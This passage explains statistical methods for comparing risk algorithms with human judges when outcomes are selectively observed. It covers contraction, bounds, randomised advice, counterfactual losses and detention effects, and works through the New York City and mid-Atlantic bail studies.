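Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. The analyst starts with the most lenient judge, who in this example releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. Of those 900, 191 miss court. The analyst then ranks the 900 by the algorithm's risk score and removes the riskiest until 700 remain, the number the stricter judge released. If 102 of those 700 missed court, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge, who had 105 misses. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the court saw whether each of the 900 appeared.

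The 102 reflects both the lenient judge's decisions and the algorithm's, though, because she had already jailed 100 people before it ranked anyone. Suppose the algorithm would have released 50 of them. Contraction replaces those 50, whose outcomes nobody saw, with 50 others who have higher risk scores but known outcomes. If the lenient judge jails only people she has serious private worries about, this swap makes the algorithm look better than it is. Contraction works best when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone and has heard many cases. It can't assess an algorithm that would release more people than she does.

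The lenient judge's records are useful even without the ranking. Of the 700 people in her caseload whom the algorithm would release, she released 650, and 91 of them missed court. Apart from chance differences between the two caseloads, the algorithm's total must be at least 91, and at most 141 if the other 50 would all have missed court too. The lower limit rules out the 84 that imputation gave, so the stricter judge must have jailed people who were riskier than they looked on paper. The algorithm beats the stricter judge only if fewer than 14 of the 50 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court.

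*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods of this kind as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, one that affects the decision but is unrelated to the defendant's hidden characteristics, and examines the conditions under which differences between judges determine an algorithm's error cost exactly.

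Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, go beyond the most lenient judge and estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given risk score. Their method has three steps:

1. Take all the defendants below a cutoff and compare how they behave under judges who release different shares of them. In the example, the stricter judge releases 86% of the low-scoring group, and 12% of those miss court. The lenient judge releases 93%, and 14% miss court. A straight line through these two points reaches 16% when everyone goes free, so the algorithm's 700 releases would lead to 112 missed court dates.
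2. Repeat this for many cutoffs, so as to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.
3. Calculate the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for chance error in each judge's record.

The algorithm now loses, with a total of 112 against 105, although it won under imputation and contraction. The result depends on the shape of the line in a region with no data. If the rate levelled off at 14%, the algorithm's total would be 98 and it would win again. With only two judges, the line could also reflect a difference in skill, since the lenient judge may be worse at predicting who will come back.

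Angelova and colleagues applied the method to the judges of a large city. Their method doesn't require all the judges to be equally skilled, as many methods that use judges as instruments effectively do, but it does require the line to give the right average for people whom no judge released. As a check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and calculated bounds for everyone else. The results were similar, the main one being that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so the study bears directly on human authority mandates.

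### Reporting a range

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can report bounds instead. The range from 72 to 172 is a worst-case bound, the widest the judge's records allow without any assumption about the jailed defendants. It is wide enough that the algorithm could be clearly better than the judge or much worse.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop a middle course, in which the analyst states how much the risks of jailed and released people with the same file might differ. Among people with a given file, let μ be the rate at which released defendants miss court, π the share whom judges jail, and δ the jailed group's rate minus the released group's. The rate for everyone with that file is then

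μ + πδ.

Setting δ to zero gives imputation, and allowing it any possible value gives the worst case. Between the two, the analyst can limit the jailed group's risk to some multiple of the released group's. The 100 disputed defendants have released lookalikes who miss court 12% of the time, which gives these ranges:

| Risk of the jailed, relative to released lookalikes | Algorithm's total |
|---|---|
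| The same | 84 |
| Between half and double | 78 to 96 |
| Between a third and triple | 76 to 108 |
| No limit | 72 to 172 |

The most useful figure is the multiple at which the conclusion changes, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level. Here it is 2.75, since 2.75 times 12 is 33. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the judge is good enough at spotting hidden risk for the jailed defendants to be 2.75 times as risky as they look. The lenient judge's records show that at least 19 of the 100 would have missed court, so the true multiple is at least about 1.6. That lower bound makes the algorithm's win look much less secure than imputation did.

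Many other methods limit how strongly hidden facts could have influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues instead limit the difference in outcomes, because it is hard to reason about what swayed a judge or doctor in the past. Their framework can also use other evidence to narrow the range, such as differences between randomly assigned judges. They point out that contraction amounts to choosing a single value from the range those differences allow.

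Researchers can also use a proxy outcome, such as whether someone who was refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card. The proxy has to match the real outcome as often among people who were refused as among people who got the loan, but nobody can check this for those who were refused.

Rambachan and colleagues tried their methods on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences between applicants, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be to close this gap. The reader still has to judge whether differences that large are plausible, but a loan officer can answer that more easily than whether hidden differences exist at all.

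### Randomising the advice

An experiment can solve part of the problem without forcing a judge to release anyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that if a court randomises whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation, the data identify exactly how much the advice changes the cost of errors. The cost in each group of hearings remains unknown.

Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without the advice, the judge releases 700 people; 105 miss court and 595 come back. In another 1,000 hearings with the advice, the judge releases 720 people; 100 miss court and 620 come back. False negatives, the released people who miss court, fall by five. Nobody can count the false positives, the people in jail who would have come back.

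Let N be the number of people in each thousand who would come back if released. Randomisation makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance. There are N − 595 false positives without the advice and N − 620 with it, so the advice prevents 25, whatever N is. The total saving is 5 + 25r.

D'Amour shows that this calculation needs only the release rate and the number of bad outcomes, which researchers using earlier methods already record. The change in cost is (1 + r) times the change in missed court dates, minus r times the change in releases. In the example, this is −5(1 + r) − 20r, again a saving of 5 + 25r.

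The proof holds however the judge decides and whatever private facts she uses, which is a great advantage over imputation. But it requires that the advice affect the defendant only through the decision. That could fail if the judge told a defendant that the algorithm had rated him likely to abscond, because hearing this might change his behaviour. The advice in one case must also not influence the judge's decision in the next. A judge who sees scores in half her cases could learn from them, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

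The experiment gives only bounds for the algorithm alone. The uncertainty comes from people whom the judge jails and the algorithm would release. With one group of hearings, the range for the difference in cost has a width of (1 + r) times the number of such people. For the 100 disputed defendants, the range runs from a saving of 33(1 + r) to a loss of 67(1 + r), a width of 100(1 + r).

Combining the hearings held with and without the advice can narrow the range. Suppose the algorithm would release 700 people in each thousand. Without the advice, the judge releases 600, of whom 72 miss court and 528 come back. With it, she releases 640, of whom 70 miss court and 570 come back. The algorithm's 700 must therefore include at least 72 people who would miss court and at least 570 who would come back. This puts the number who would miss court between 72 and 130, compared with 72 to 172 using only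 the hearings without advice and 70 to 130 using only those with it. D'Amour notes that such bounds can be tighter than those found by comparing the algorithm with only the most lenient decider.

The result is exact for the value of the advice, but the welfare loss from requiring a human to make the final decision can only be narrowed to a range. In this example, if r is 0.2, replacing a judge who sees the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone could avoid the equivalent of about 30 false negatives per thousand hearings or add the equivalent of 40. Because the range includes both gains and losses, the experiment doesn't establish whether judges improve on the algorithm, even if it shows that the advice helps judges.

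Bounds can show which of two deciders did better if the two differ enough. In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the unaided judge did better than the algorithm if a needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower ratios, they could not tell from the data which did better. The method also works for an algorithm that no court has used, because an analyst only has to compute what the algorithm would have recommended in past cases. The researchers did this with Llama 3, a language model, and found that it was also harsher than the judge.

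### Comparing rules and worst cases

An analyst can sometimes rank two algorithms with certainty without knowing exactly how well either performs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms that a policymaker judges by their accuracy for each of two groups and by fairness between the groups. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Missing outcomes make both the algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain, and the analyst has to use the same values for those outcomes when calculating both.

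Liu and colleagues derive a test for one definition of fairness, under which an algorithm should act against similar shares of each group. The test checks whether the current algorithm would be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it would not, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

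Some comparisons don't depend on the missing outcomes. Suppose judges released 80% of the people with a certain file, and 55% of everyone with that file was released and missed court. Even if all of the jailed 20% would have appeared in court, most people with that file would miss it, so an algorithm that predicts they will miss court is more accurate than one that predicts they won't. But the more accurate algorithm could still have a higher welfare cost if r isn't 1. Liu and colleagues are still working on applications to real data.

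Rare, severe losses are harder to assess than average losses. In Yang's estimate of the cost of detention, a few murders determined the result, and so few cases could easily go unobserved. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

In one of Mansouri's examples, the outcome is known for only a quarter of cases, and half of those end badly. An algorithm that always predicts a good outcome then has the same accuracy on the known cases as one that always predicts a bad outcome. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the average loss in the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the algorithm that predicts good outcomes and 1 for the other. If all the hidden outcomes are bad, the two figures swap, so more data from the same process could not show which algorithm is safer.

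Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how far the odds of a bad outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same file. If half of the observed cases end badly and the odds can differ by a factor of two, then between a third and two thirds of the hidden cases end badly. Mansouri also suggests looking up hidden outcomes first if they are cheap to trace, have a wide range of possible risks, and could greatly change the severe losses. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

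A missing outcome can be looked up only if it happened but went unrecorded, as when a patient falls ill and goes to a different hospital. A jailed defendant never had the chance to miss court, so no audit can recover what he would have done. A court could learn more about such defendants only by releasing some of them in future, perhaps by lottery in borderline cases. Many judges would reasonably refuse to release anyone they thought dangerous.

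### What a decider can learn from experience

Researchers can compare many judges or run a trial, but someone who works with an algorithm every day must rely mostly on their own cases. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) argue that these cases may never be enough to show whether the algorithm is better than the person using it.

In one model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, she focuses on making the best choice in each case. She updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But she checks whether the machine was right only if she acts. If she doesn't perform the biopsy, for example, she doesn't find out whether the patient had cancer.

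Suppose a doctor thinks a shadow is harmless, but the machine recommends a biopsy. If she overrules it, she doesn't find out which of them was right, even though the machine might have detected something she missed. If both recommend a biopsy, she learns whether the patient had cancer, but little about which of them is more accurate. Her most informative cases are therefore the disagreements that end in a biopsy, and how many of those she sees depends partly on how much she doubts the machine.

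De Véricourt and Gurkan show that in some situations the doctor never decides whether the machine is better than she is. She keeps using it but regularly overrules it. She may also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better.

Systematic overriding doesn't have to come from distrust of algorithms, often called algorithm aversion, according to a press release from ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work. The doctor's overrides would look like aversion from the outside, but she could have no prejudice against machines, update her beliefs correctly and still fail to learn whether she or the machine is better. Encouraging her to trust the machine wouldn't solve this, because she still wouldn't see the outcomes she needs to compare them.

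The result weakens the argument that a human authority mandate is safe because people will learn from experience when to defer. It also weakens the case for letting a machine decide alone once its supervisors trust it, since their trust may be mistaken. Both arguments depend on evidence about patients whom the doctor would have left alone, and a hospital can get that evidence only by testing or following up some of those patients.

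## When is a wrong prediction a harm?

If a hospital followed up every patient its doctors chose not to biopsy, it would learn which of them had cancer, but not how many a biopsy would have helped. Some would have died despite treatment, and others had tumours that grew too slowly to ever harm them. A predictor that flags patients in these two groups is correct, but acting on its predictions doesn't help them.

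The welfare effect of a decision is a treatment effect: the difference between what happens if someone acts and what happens if nobody does. Let τ be this difference for one case, counting everyone affected. When an algorithm replaces a person, only the cases that the two would decide differently matter:

welfare gain = (sum of τ where only the algorithm acts) − (sum of τ where only the person acts).

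Counting errors is a special case of this sum in which τ takes only two values. For bail, if C is the harm of a crime and D the harm of detention, counting errors means assuming that detaining someone is worth C − D if he would otherwise have offended and −D if he wouldn't.

That assumption can fail badly when acting doesn't reliably prevent the bad outcome. As Perdomo (2024) notes in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, over half of US public schools use systems that predict which students will drop out, so that they can direct scarce counselling to them. Suppose a school district can counsel 100 students, and its teachers and an algorithm would choose different ones:

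| 100 students chosen by | Would drop out without counselling | Would drop out with it | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Teachers | 30 | 15 | 15 |

When the algorithm and the teachers flag the same number of students, the algorithm produces 20 more true positives and 20 fewer false positives. Yet replacing the teachers with it would lead to 13 more dropouts, because the students at greatest risk have problems that a counsellor can't fix. In another district, the students at greatest risk might benefit most from counselling, and then the algorithm's greater accuracy would reduce dropouts. The students' risks alone aren't enough to tell which of these cases applies to a district.

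### What detention changes

Jailing defendants before trial prevents them from committing crimes against the public while they are there, but it also affects what they do afterwards. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, estimated these effects for over 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, using court records linked to tax records. The ACLU's *Index of Exhibits* (2019) reproduces the paper for a federal lawsuit.

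Bail judges in both places worked rotating shifts, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges. The researchers measured each judge's leniency from that judge's other cases in the same year, and counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of the hearing.

Every judge would have released an estimated 51% of the defendants and detained an estimated 36%. The results apply to the remaining 13%, the marginal defendants. They don't cover people on whom all the judges agree, although an algorithm might change those decisions too.

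| Outcome for marginal defendants | Effect of release | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Found guilty | −14.0 points | 4.2 |
| Pleaded guilty | −10.8 points | 5.2 |
| Missed a court date (Philadelphia only) | +15.6 points | 4.6 |
| Rearrested before the case ended | +18.9 points | 4.2 |
| Rearrested after the case ended | −12.1 points | 5.5 |
| Rearrested at any time within two years | +1.5 points | 6.3 |
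| In formal employment three to four years later | +9.4 points | 5.7 |
| Yearly earnings three to four years later | +$948 | $1,128 |

An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The effects on conviction and missed court dates meet that threshold, but the effect on employment is slightly below it and the effect on earnings is far below it. Dobbie and Yang's estimate of a $29,000 lifetime loss draws on this research, so it is weakly supported.

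Release probably reduces convictions because people in jail can often get out soonest by pleading guilty. The later gains in employment were concentrated among people who had avoided a conviction, which suggests that a criminal record makes people less likely to have a job. Both harms can fall on someone the judge correctly considered dangerous, so they should be counted for true positives as well as false positives.

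### A crime now or a crime later

Detention prevented some crimes while the case was open but seems to have caused others later. For every 100 marginal defendants released, police filed about 109 more criminal counts before their cases ended and 73 fewer afterwards. A researcher who stopped counting at the end of the case would conclude that detaining those 100 defendants prevented 109 counts. Over two years, the net reduction is 35, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

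A delayed crime changes the threshold for detention. Suppose that jailing someone raises the chance of a later crime by s, and that the later crime is as bad as the one detention might prevent. Jailing a person who would offend with probability p now prevents an expected harm of pC but causes a harm of D + sC. It does more good than harm only if

p > D/C + s.

If detention is a tenth as bad as the crime, the risk threshold for detention is 10% when detention has no effect on later crime. If s is 12%, roughly the estimate above, the threshold rises to 22%. The error cost ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.28, because each false positive now carries an added risk of crime. A court that jails everyone above 10% would jail some people with risks between 10% and 22% who would have offended. Those cases would count as successes in a tally of errors, even though jailing everyone in that range does more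 harm than good.

This calculation assumes s is the same for everyone. In the data, release reduced later rearrests by 15.5 percentage points among defendants with no prior offence in the past year and by 5.3 points among the rest. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, mistaken detention does the most harm to the defendants who look safest, and they may be the ones it makes more dangerous.

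Other studies support the effect on conviction more firmly than the effect on crime. Dobbie and colleagues cite parallel research in which detention raised conviction by about 7 points in Philadelphia and 7 to 13 in New York City. *Pretrial detention and conviction* puts the increase in Bogotá at 48 points. But Jaramillo and Mejía (2026), in *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment*, found that detention in Bogotá reduced rearrests by 9 points, with larger effects for longer stays. So an analyst can't assume that a value of s from Philadelphia applies elsewhere.

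Research on felony cases in Virginia gives some evidence that convictions themselves do lasting damage. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* finds that a conviction without a prison sentence increases reoffending over the long term, while incarceration reduces it only briefly.

The method also assumes that judges affect these outcomes only by releasing or detaining people, and that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2019), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, tested the two assumptions together on conviction data from Miami-Dade and rejected them, so at least one is false there. (The version in the *American Economic Review* applies the test to New York instead.) The estimates can still be a sensible average if lenient judges are generally, though not always, more likely to release each defendant. Dobbie and colleagues got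 similar results when they let a judge's leniency vary with the type of crime, which makes a large bias less likely.

### Scoring a decision by more than one outcome

A table of errors usually classifies people by what would happen if nobody acted. Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that this is only one way to classify them. Suppose a doctor treats a patient who would die with or without treatment. The decision is a true positive if it is judged by what would have happened without treatment, but a false positive if it is judged by what happens with treatment.

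A loss function measures how bad each decision is. A standard loss depends only on the decision and the outcome that follows it. Koch and Imai study counterfactual losses, which can also depend on what would have happened under the other options. With these, a doctor could treat killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save one who would have died.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Suppose that 60% of patients in a large trial survive with a treatment and 50% survive without it. The trial would produce the same data whether the treatment saves 10 patients in every 100 and kills none, or saves 50 and kills 40. If each death it causes counts as much as two deaths it fails to prevent, its value is +10 in the first case and −30 in the second.

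Koch and Imai prove that data can rank decision rules under a counterfactual loss only if the loss is additive. This means that each term affecting the ranking depends on the decision and a single possible outcome, never on two outcomes together. They assume what statisticians call strong ignorability, which has two parts:

- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision was unrelated to how they would fare under any of the options.
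- Every option had some chance of being chosen for people of each kind.

Both conditions hold in a trial that randomises the decision, but both may fail in ordinary court records. The first condition is the same doubtful assumption that imputation requires.

When there are only two options, every additive loss ranks decision rules in the same way as some standard loss, so an additive loss adds nothing if a judge can only release or detain. If the judge can also order supervision, an additive loss can penalise detaining someone whom supervision would have kept out of trouble, which no standard loss can do.

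However, it can't add a special penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that depends on what the same person would do both with and without supervision. Koch and Imai show that data can support this penalty too if a harsher decision never causes a crime that a milder one would have avoided. That assumption is plausible for crimes before trial, but much less so once the outcome includes later crimes, given what Dobbie and colleagues found.

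### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even a well-designed study of treatment effects can measure the wrong thing. Courts record arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. Detention increases convictions, and if a conviction makes the police more likely to catch someone, detention could raise later arrests without raising crime. Dobbie and colleagues calculated that for detention to have no real effect on later crime, marginal defendants who had been in jail would have to be over 13 percentage points more likely to be caught than those who had gone free. Differences in detection probably don't explain the whole result, but they could explain part of it.

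A proxy can also hide differences in severity. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), a study of over 15,000 felony defendants in New Mexico, notes that many studies count all rearrests together, from serious felonies to petty misdemeanours. An algorithm could then appear to prevent more crime by jailing shoplifters while releasing violent people.

In health care, spending can be a misleading proxy for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 for an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted spending, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Even if it had predicted spending perfectly, it could have directed extra care to the wrong patients.

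Omitting a payoff is a different problem, because the target may be measured accurately but leave out an outcome that matters. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and had a small, statistically insignificant effect on rearrests, but it raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Judged only by rearrests, it did almost no harm. By that standard, a judge who detained a few people because they seemed likely to miss court would look mistaken, even though preventing missed appearances is a legitimate aim.

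In the best-known New York study of bail algorithms, "crime" is mostly shorthand for missing court. Even a prediction target that covers both crime and missed court dates leaves out the convictions and lost jobs that detention causes.

Researchers can reply that they don't have to rely on one target, because they can rank defendants by one outcome and then check whether the resulting decisions also do better on others. In another paper among the ACLU exhibits, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm could reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities at the same time. If an algorithm does at least as well as the judge on every measured outcome and better on some, it can't be worse overall under any set of positive weights on those outcomes. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the judge was trading one measured outcome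 for another.

The reply doesn't cover outcomes that nobody recorded. Dobbie and colleagues, for example, couldn't observe informal earnings or whether strict bail deters crime by other people. Adding outcomes also helps little if they share the same flaw. Arrests for theft and arrests for assault, for instance, may both depend on where the police patrol. And these checks usually compare risks rather than treatment effects. In the school example, the students the algorithm selects might also be more likely to fail exams and to be unemployed at 20. The algorithm would then predict all three outcomes better but still prevent fewer dropouts.

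### Better predictions or more help

Suppose an algorithm does predict treatment effects, and its target leaves nothing out. Improving its predictions may still be a poor way to improve welfare if the alternative is to help more people. Perdomo models a planner who can give some benefit, such as tutoring, to a share α of the population. The benefit's effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predictor explains a share γ² of their variance. Choosing the people with the highest predicted effects produces an average gain, across the whole population, of

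αμ + γσφ(z),

where z is the cutoff that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The first term is what the planner would get by choosing people at random. The second is the value of prediction.

In a hypothetical district with 100,000 students and 1,000 tutoring places, tutoring raises test scores by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The current predictor explains 9% of the variance, so γ is 0.3.

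| Policy | Total points gained |
|---|---|
| 1,000 places, filled at random | 5,000 |
| 1,000 places, current predictor | 9,000 |
| 1,000 places, predictor that explains twice as much variance | 10,700 |
| 1,000 places, perfect predictor | 18,300 |
| 2,000 places, current predictor | 17,300 |

Doubling the number of places is worth nearly as much as having a perfect predictor, which no one knows how to build. When effects vary widely compared with their average, Perdomo finds that a small increase in access (α) is worth roughly γ/α times as much as an equal increase in accuracy (γ), so the case for adding places is stronger when there are fewer of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone finds a job, expanding access usually has an even larger advantage.

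The planner also has to compare costs, because 1,000 more places might be far more expensive than better data. The result applies only to benefits that help most of the people who might receive them. Perdomo excludes invasive medical tests, for example, because they can harm patients, and detention fails the condition more obviously. A court can't improve welfare by jailing more people, so better predictions may be worth relatively more for detention decisions. But a court could offer defendants reminders or transport to their hearings. If these work, extending them to everyone could prevent more missed court dates than choosing more accurately whom to jail.

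## How many crimes and days in jail does the gap amount to?

An analyst can replace the invented court with real ones from three bail studies. In New York City and a large mid-Atlantic city, researchers estimate that an algorithm would have made fewer errors than the judges did. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge imposed needless bail less often than an algorithm would have.

### Re-ranking New York's defendants

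Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for this research in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They collected the records of 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and fitted an algorithm to roughly fifty facts about each case, such as the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The algorithm predicted the risk that a defendant would miss court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. The researchers then simulated a court that jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk first.

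The judges jailed 26.4% of defendants, and another 11.3% went free and then missed court. At the same jailing rate, the algorithm would have reduced missed appearances by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed 41.9% fewer people while keeping missed appearances constant. The paper calls the outcome "crime", but in these two results the word means only missing court.

Both figures depend on what the jailed defendants would have done at liberty. The best estimate assumes that they were no riskier than released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried harsher assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient fifth of judges would have jailed:

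| Per 10,000 defendants | Missed court, at the judges' jailing rate | Jailed, at the judges' rate of missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,134 | 2,639 |
| Algorithm, best estimate | 854 | 1,531 |
| Algorithm, if those people were twice as risky as they looked | 890 | 1,733 |
| Algorithm, if they were three times as risky | 926 | 1,920 |
| Algorithm, if all of them would have missed court | 1,049 | 2,343 |

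The paper gives the worst-case reductions as 14.4% for missed appearances and 18.5% for jailing. But the rates in the same column (the last row above) imply reductions of only 7.5% and 11%, so one set of worst-case figures must be wrong. In the other columns, the percentages and rates roughly agree. On the more cautious figures, the algorithm would have prevented at least 85 missed appearances per 10,000 defendants. The best estimate is 280.

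The algorithm outperforms the judges even in the worst case because most of its advantage comes from jailing risky people whom the judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. For example, judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed court.

Because this is a matched-rate comparison, the algorithm would also have jailed 280 fewer people who would have come to court. It is therefore better at any value of r.

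Kleinberg and colleagues also used contraction, in which the algorithm chooses more people to jail from among those whom lenient judges released. This requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it doesn't test the algorithm on all defendants. The strictest fifth of judges jailed 2,230 more people per 10,000 defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 31% fewer missed appearances. Choosing whom to jail by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 1,120 more people jailed per 10,000.

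A simpler model, trained to predict whether a judge would jail a given defendant, achieved about half of that saving. It used no information about who later missed court. Following its predictions would have meant 1,660 extra people in jail, instead of 2,230. Models of individual judges also did better than the actual judges, so the improvement doesn't come only from pooling many opinions. Much of the judges' disadvantage therefore seems to be inconsistency, which a court could reduce without knowing anything new about defendants' risks.

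New York's judges already had a recommendation from a six-question checklist, so the gap doesn't strictly compare the algorithm with judges deciding alone, though the checklist was a weak predictor and judges seem to have given it only modest weight. The simulation behind the gap also assumes that the court follows the algorithm in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues don't propose this as a policy and say the actual effect of giving judges the tool would depend on when they overrode it.

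### What happens to violent crime

In New York, by the researchers' estimates, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would have reduced both missed appearances and every kind of rearrest they examined. Both matter, because a court could reduce missed appearances and still put the public in more danger if it jailed unreliable defendants and released violent ones instead. The estimated effects were very different when defendants were ranked by their risk of arrest for murder, rape or robbery.

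| Reduction per 10,000 defendants, at the judges' jailing rate | Ranked by risk of missing court | Ranked by risk of murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 280 (24.7%) | 38 (3.4%) |
| Any rearrest | 211 (11.1%) | 161 (8.4%) |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 42 (15.0%) | 118 (42.8%) |
| Rearrest for murder, rape or robbery | 19 (13.3%) | 79 (57.3%) |

A court can't achieve both the 24.7% and the 57.3% reductions, because the two columns are alternatives. Moving from the left column to the right prevents about 60 more arrests for the most serious crimes but allows about 240 more missed appearances. That is a good trade if one of those crimes is more than four times as bad as a missed court date, and almost everyone would agree that it is. The ranking behind the famous headline therefore probably wouldn't do the most good.

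The 79 arrests should not all be counted as the judges' mistakes, however, because state law required them to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. An algorithm designed for a different goal can outperform judges on that goal without being better at their task. The estimates for violent crime also rely on imputation, which is riskier for a rare outcome because large errors for a few defendants could change the result. Jailing one robber doesn't always prevent a robbery, since an accomplice or a rival may commit it instead.

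The gap also appears outside New York. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where most judges were supposed to consider public safety as well as flight. They counted either missing court or being rearrested as a failure. At the same release rate, an algorithm would have reduced failures by 18.8%, or 354 per 10,000 defendants. With failures held constant, it would have jailed 24.5% fewer people, or 942 fewer per 10,000 defendants. These data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use differences in leniency to check the result.

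### From people to days in jail

The number of jail days avoided depends on how long the people spared jail would have stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an average stay of about two months in New York City. For every 10,000 defendants, the algorithm would have spared 1,108 people jail, or about 66,000 days at 60 days each. When Ludwig and colleagues estimated the cost of detention, they used a stay of 115 days, which would nearly double the total.

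| Fewer days in jail per 10,000 defendants | 60-day stay | 115-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (1,108 fewer people) | 66,000 | 127,000 |
| Worst case, from the printed percentage (488 fewer) | 29,000 | 56,000 |
| Worst case, from the printed rates (296 fewer) | 18,000 | 34,000 |

New York had about 152,000 release decisions a year in this period. At 60 days a stay, the best estimate is about a million fewer days in jail a year, or 2,800 fewer people in jail on an average night. The estimates in the table range from about 270,000 to 1.9 million days a year.

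The true figure could fall outside that range because the people in question are the detainees who looked least likely to miss court, not average ones. If many of them faced minor charges, their cases may have ended quickly, often with a guilty plea. If their stays averaged 10 days, the best estimate would be only 11,000 days per 10,000 defendants. The study also counts someone who spends a week raising bail money as released, so its jailing rate leaves out those days. A reliable count would require the actual stay of each defendant whom the judge and the algorithm would treat differently.

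A court also can't get all the benefits at once. The million-day figure applies if it uses the algorithm's whole advantage to release people, in which case missed appearances don't fall. If it keeps the jailing rate constant instead, then for every 10,000 defendants, it jails 280 people who would have missed court in place of 280 who would have come back. At 60 days each, that shifts about 17,000 days of detention from people who didn't need it to people who arguably did.

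Which use is better depends on r. Per 10,000 defendants, keeping missed appearances constant removes 1,108 false positives, while keeping jailing constant removes 280 false positives and 280 false negatives. Releasing more people is better if r is above about 0.34, that is, if a needless spell in jail is at least about a third as bad as a missed court date. If a needless spell lasts two months, it very likely does at least that much harm. So the reduction in jailing is probably the more valuable of the two headline results, even though the reduction in "crime" sounds more important.

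### Judges who overrode the score

A human authority mandate lets judges use an algorithm, so the mandate's welfare cost depends on how judges use it. Angelova and colleagues studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

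The researchers counted misconduct as missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had released the same number of people in order of their scores. That is 240 extra people per 10,000 releases (95% confidence interval roughly 150 to 340), or about 200 per 10,000 defendants, since the judges released 83% of defendants. The New York figure of 280 is similar, but it includes only missed court dates.

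Angelova and colleagues estimate that the gap leads to about 300 more offences a year in the city, with a social cost of $2.8 million, or roughly $9,000 an offence. The same 2.4-point gap means that, for every 10,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 200 people who would have caused no trouble instead of 200 who, once released, did. The $2.8 million leaves out the harm to the people jailed needlessly.

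Judges varied widely around this average. An estimated 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues also report this split in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the raw data, only 76% of judges did worse, but the researchers corrected that share for chance. The correction raises it because the typical judge was well behind the algorithm, so some of the judges who seemed to beat it were probably lucky. The corrected share has a standard error of about six percentage points.

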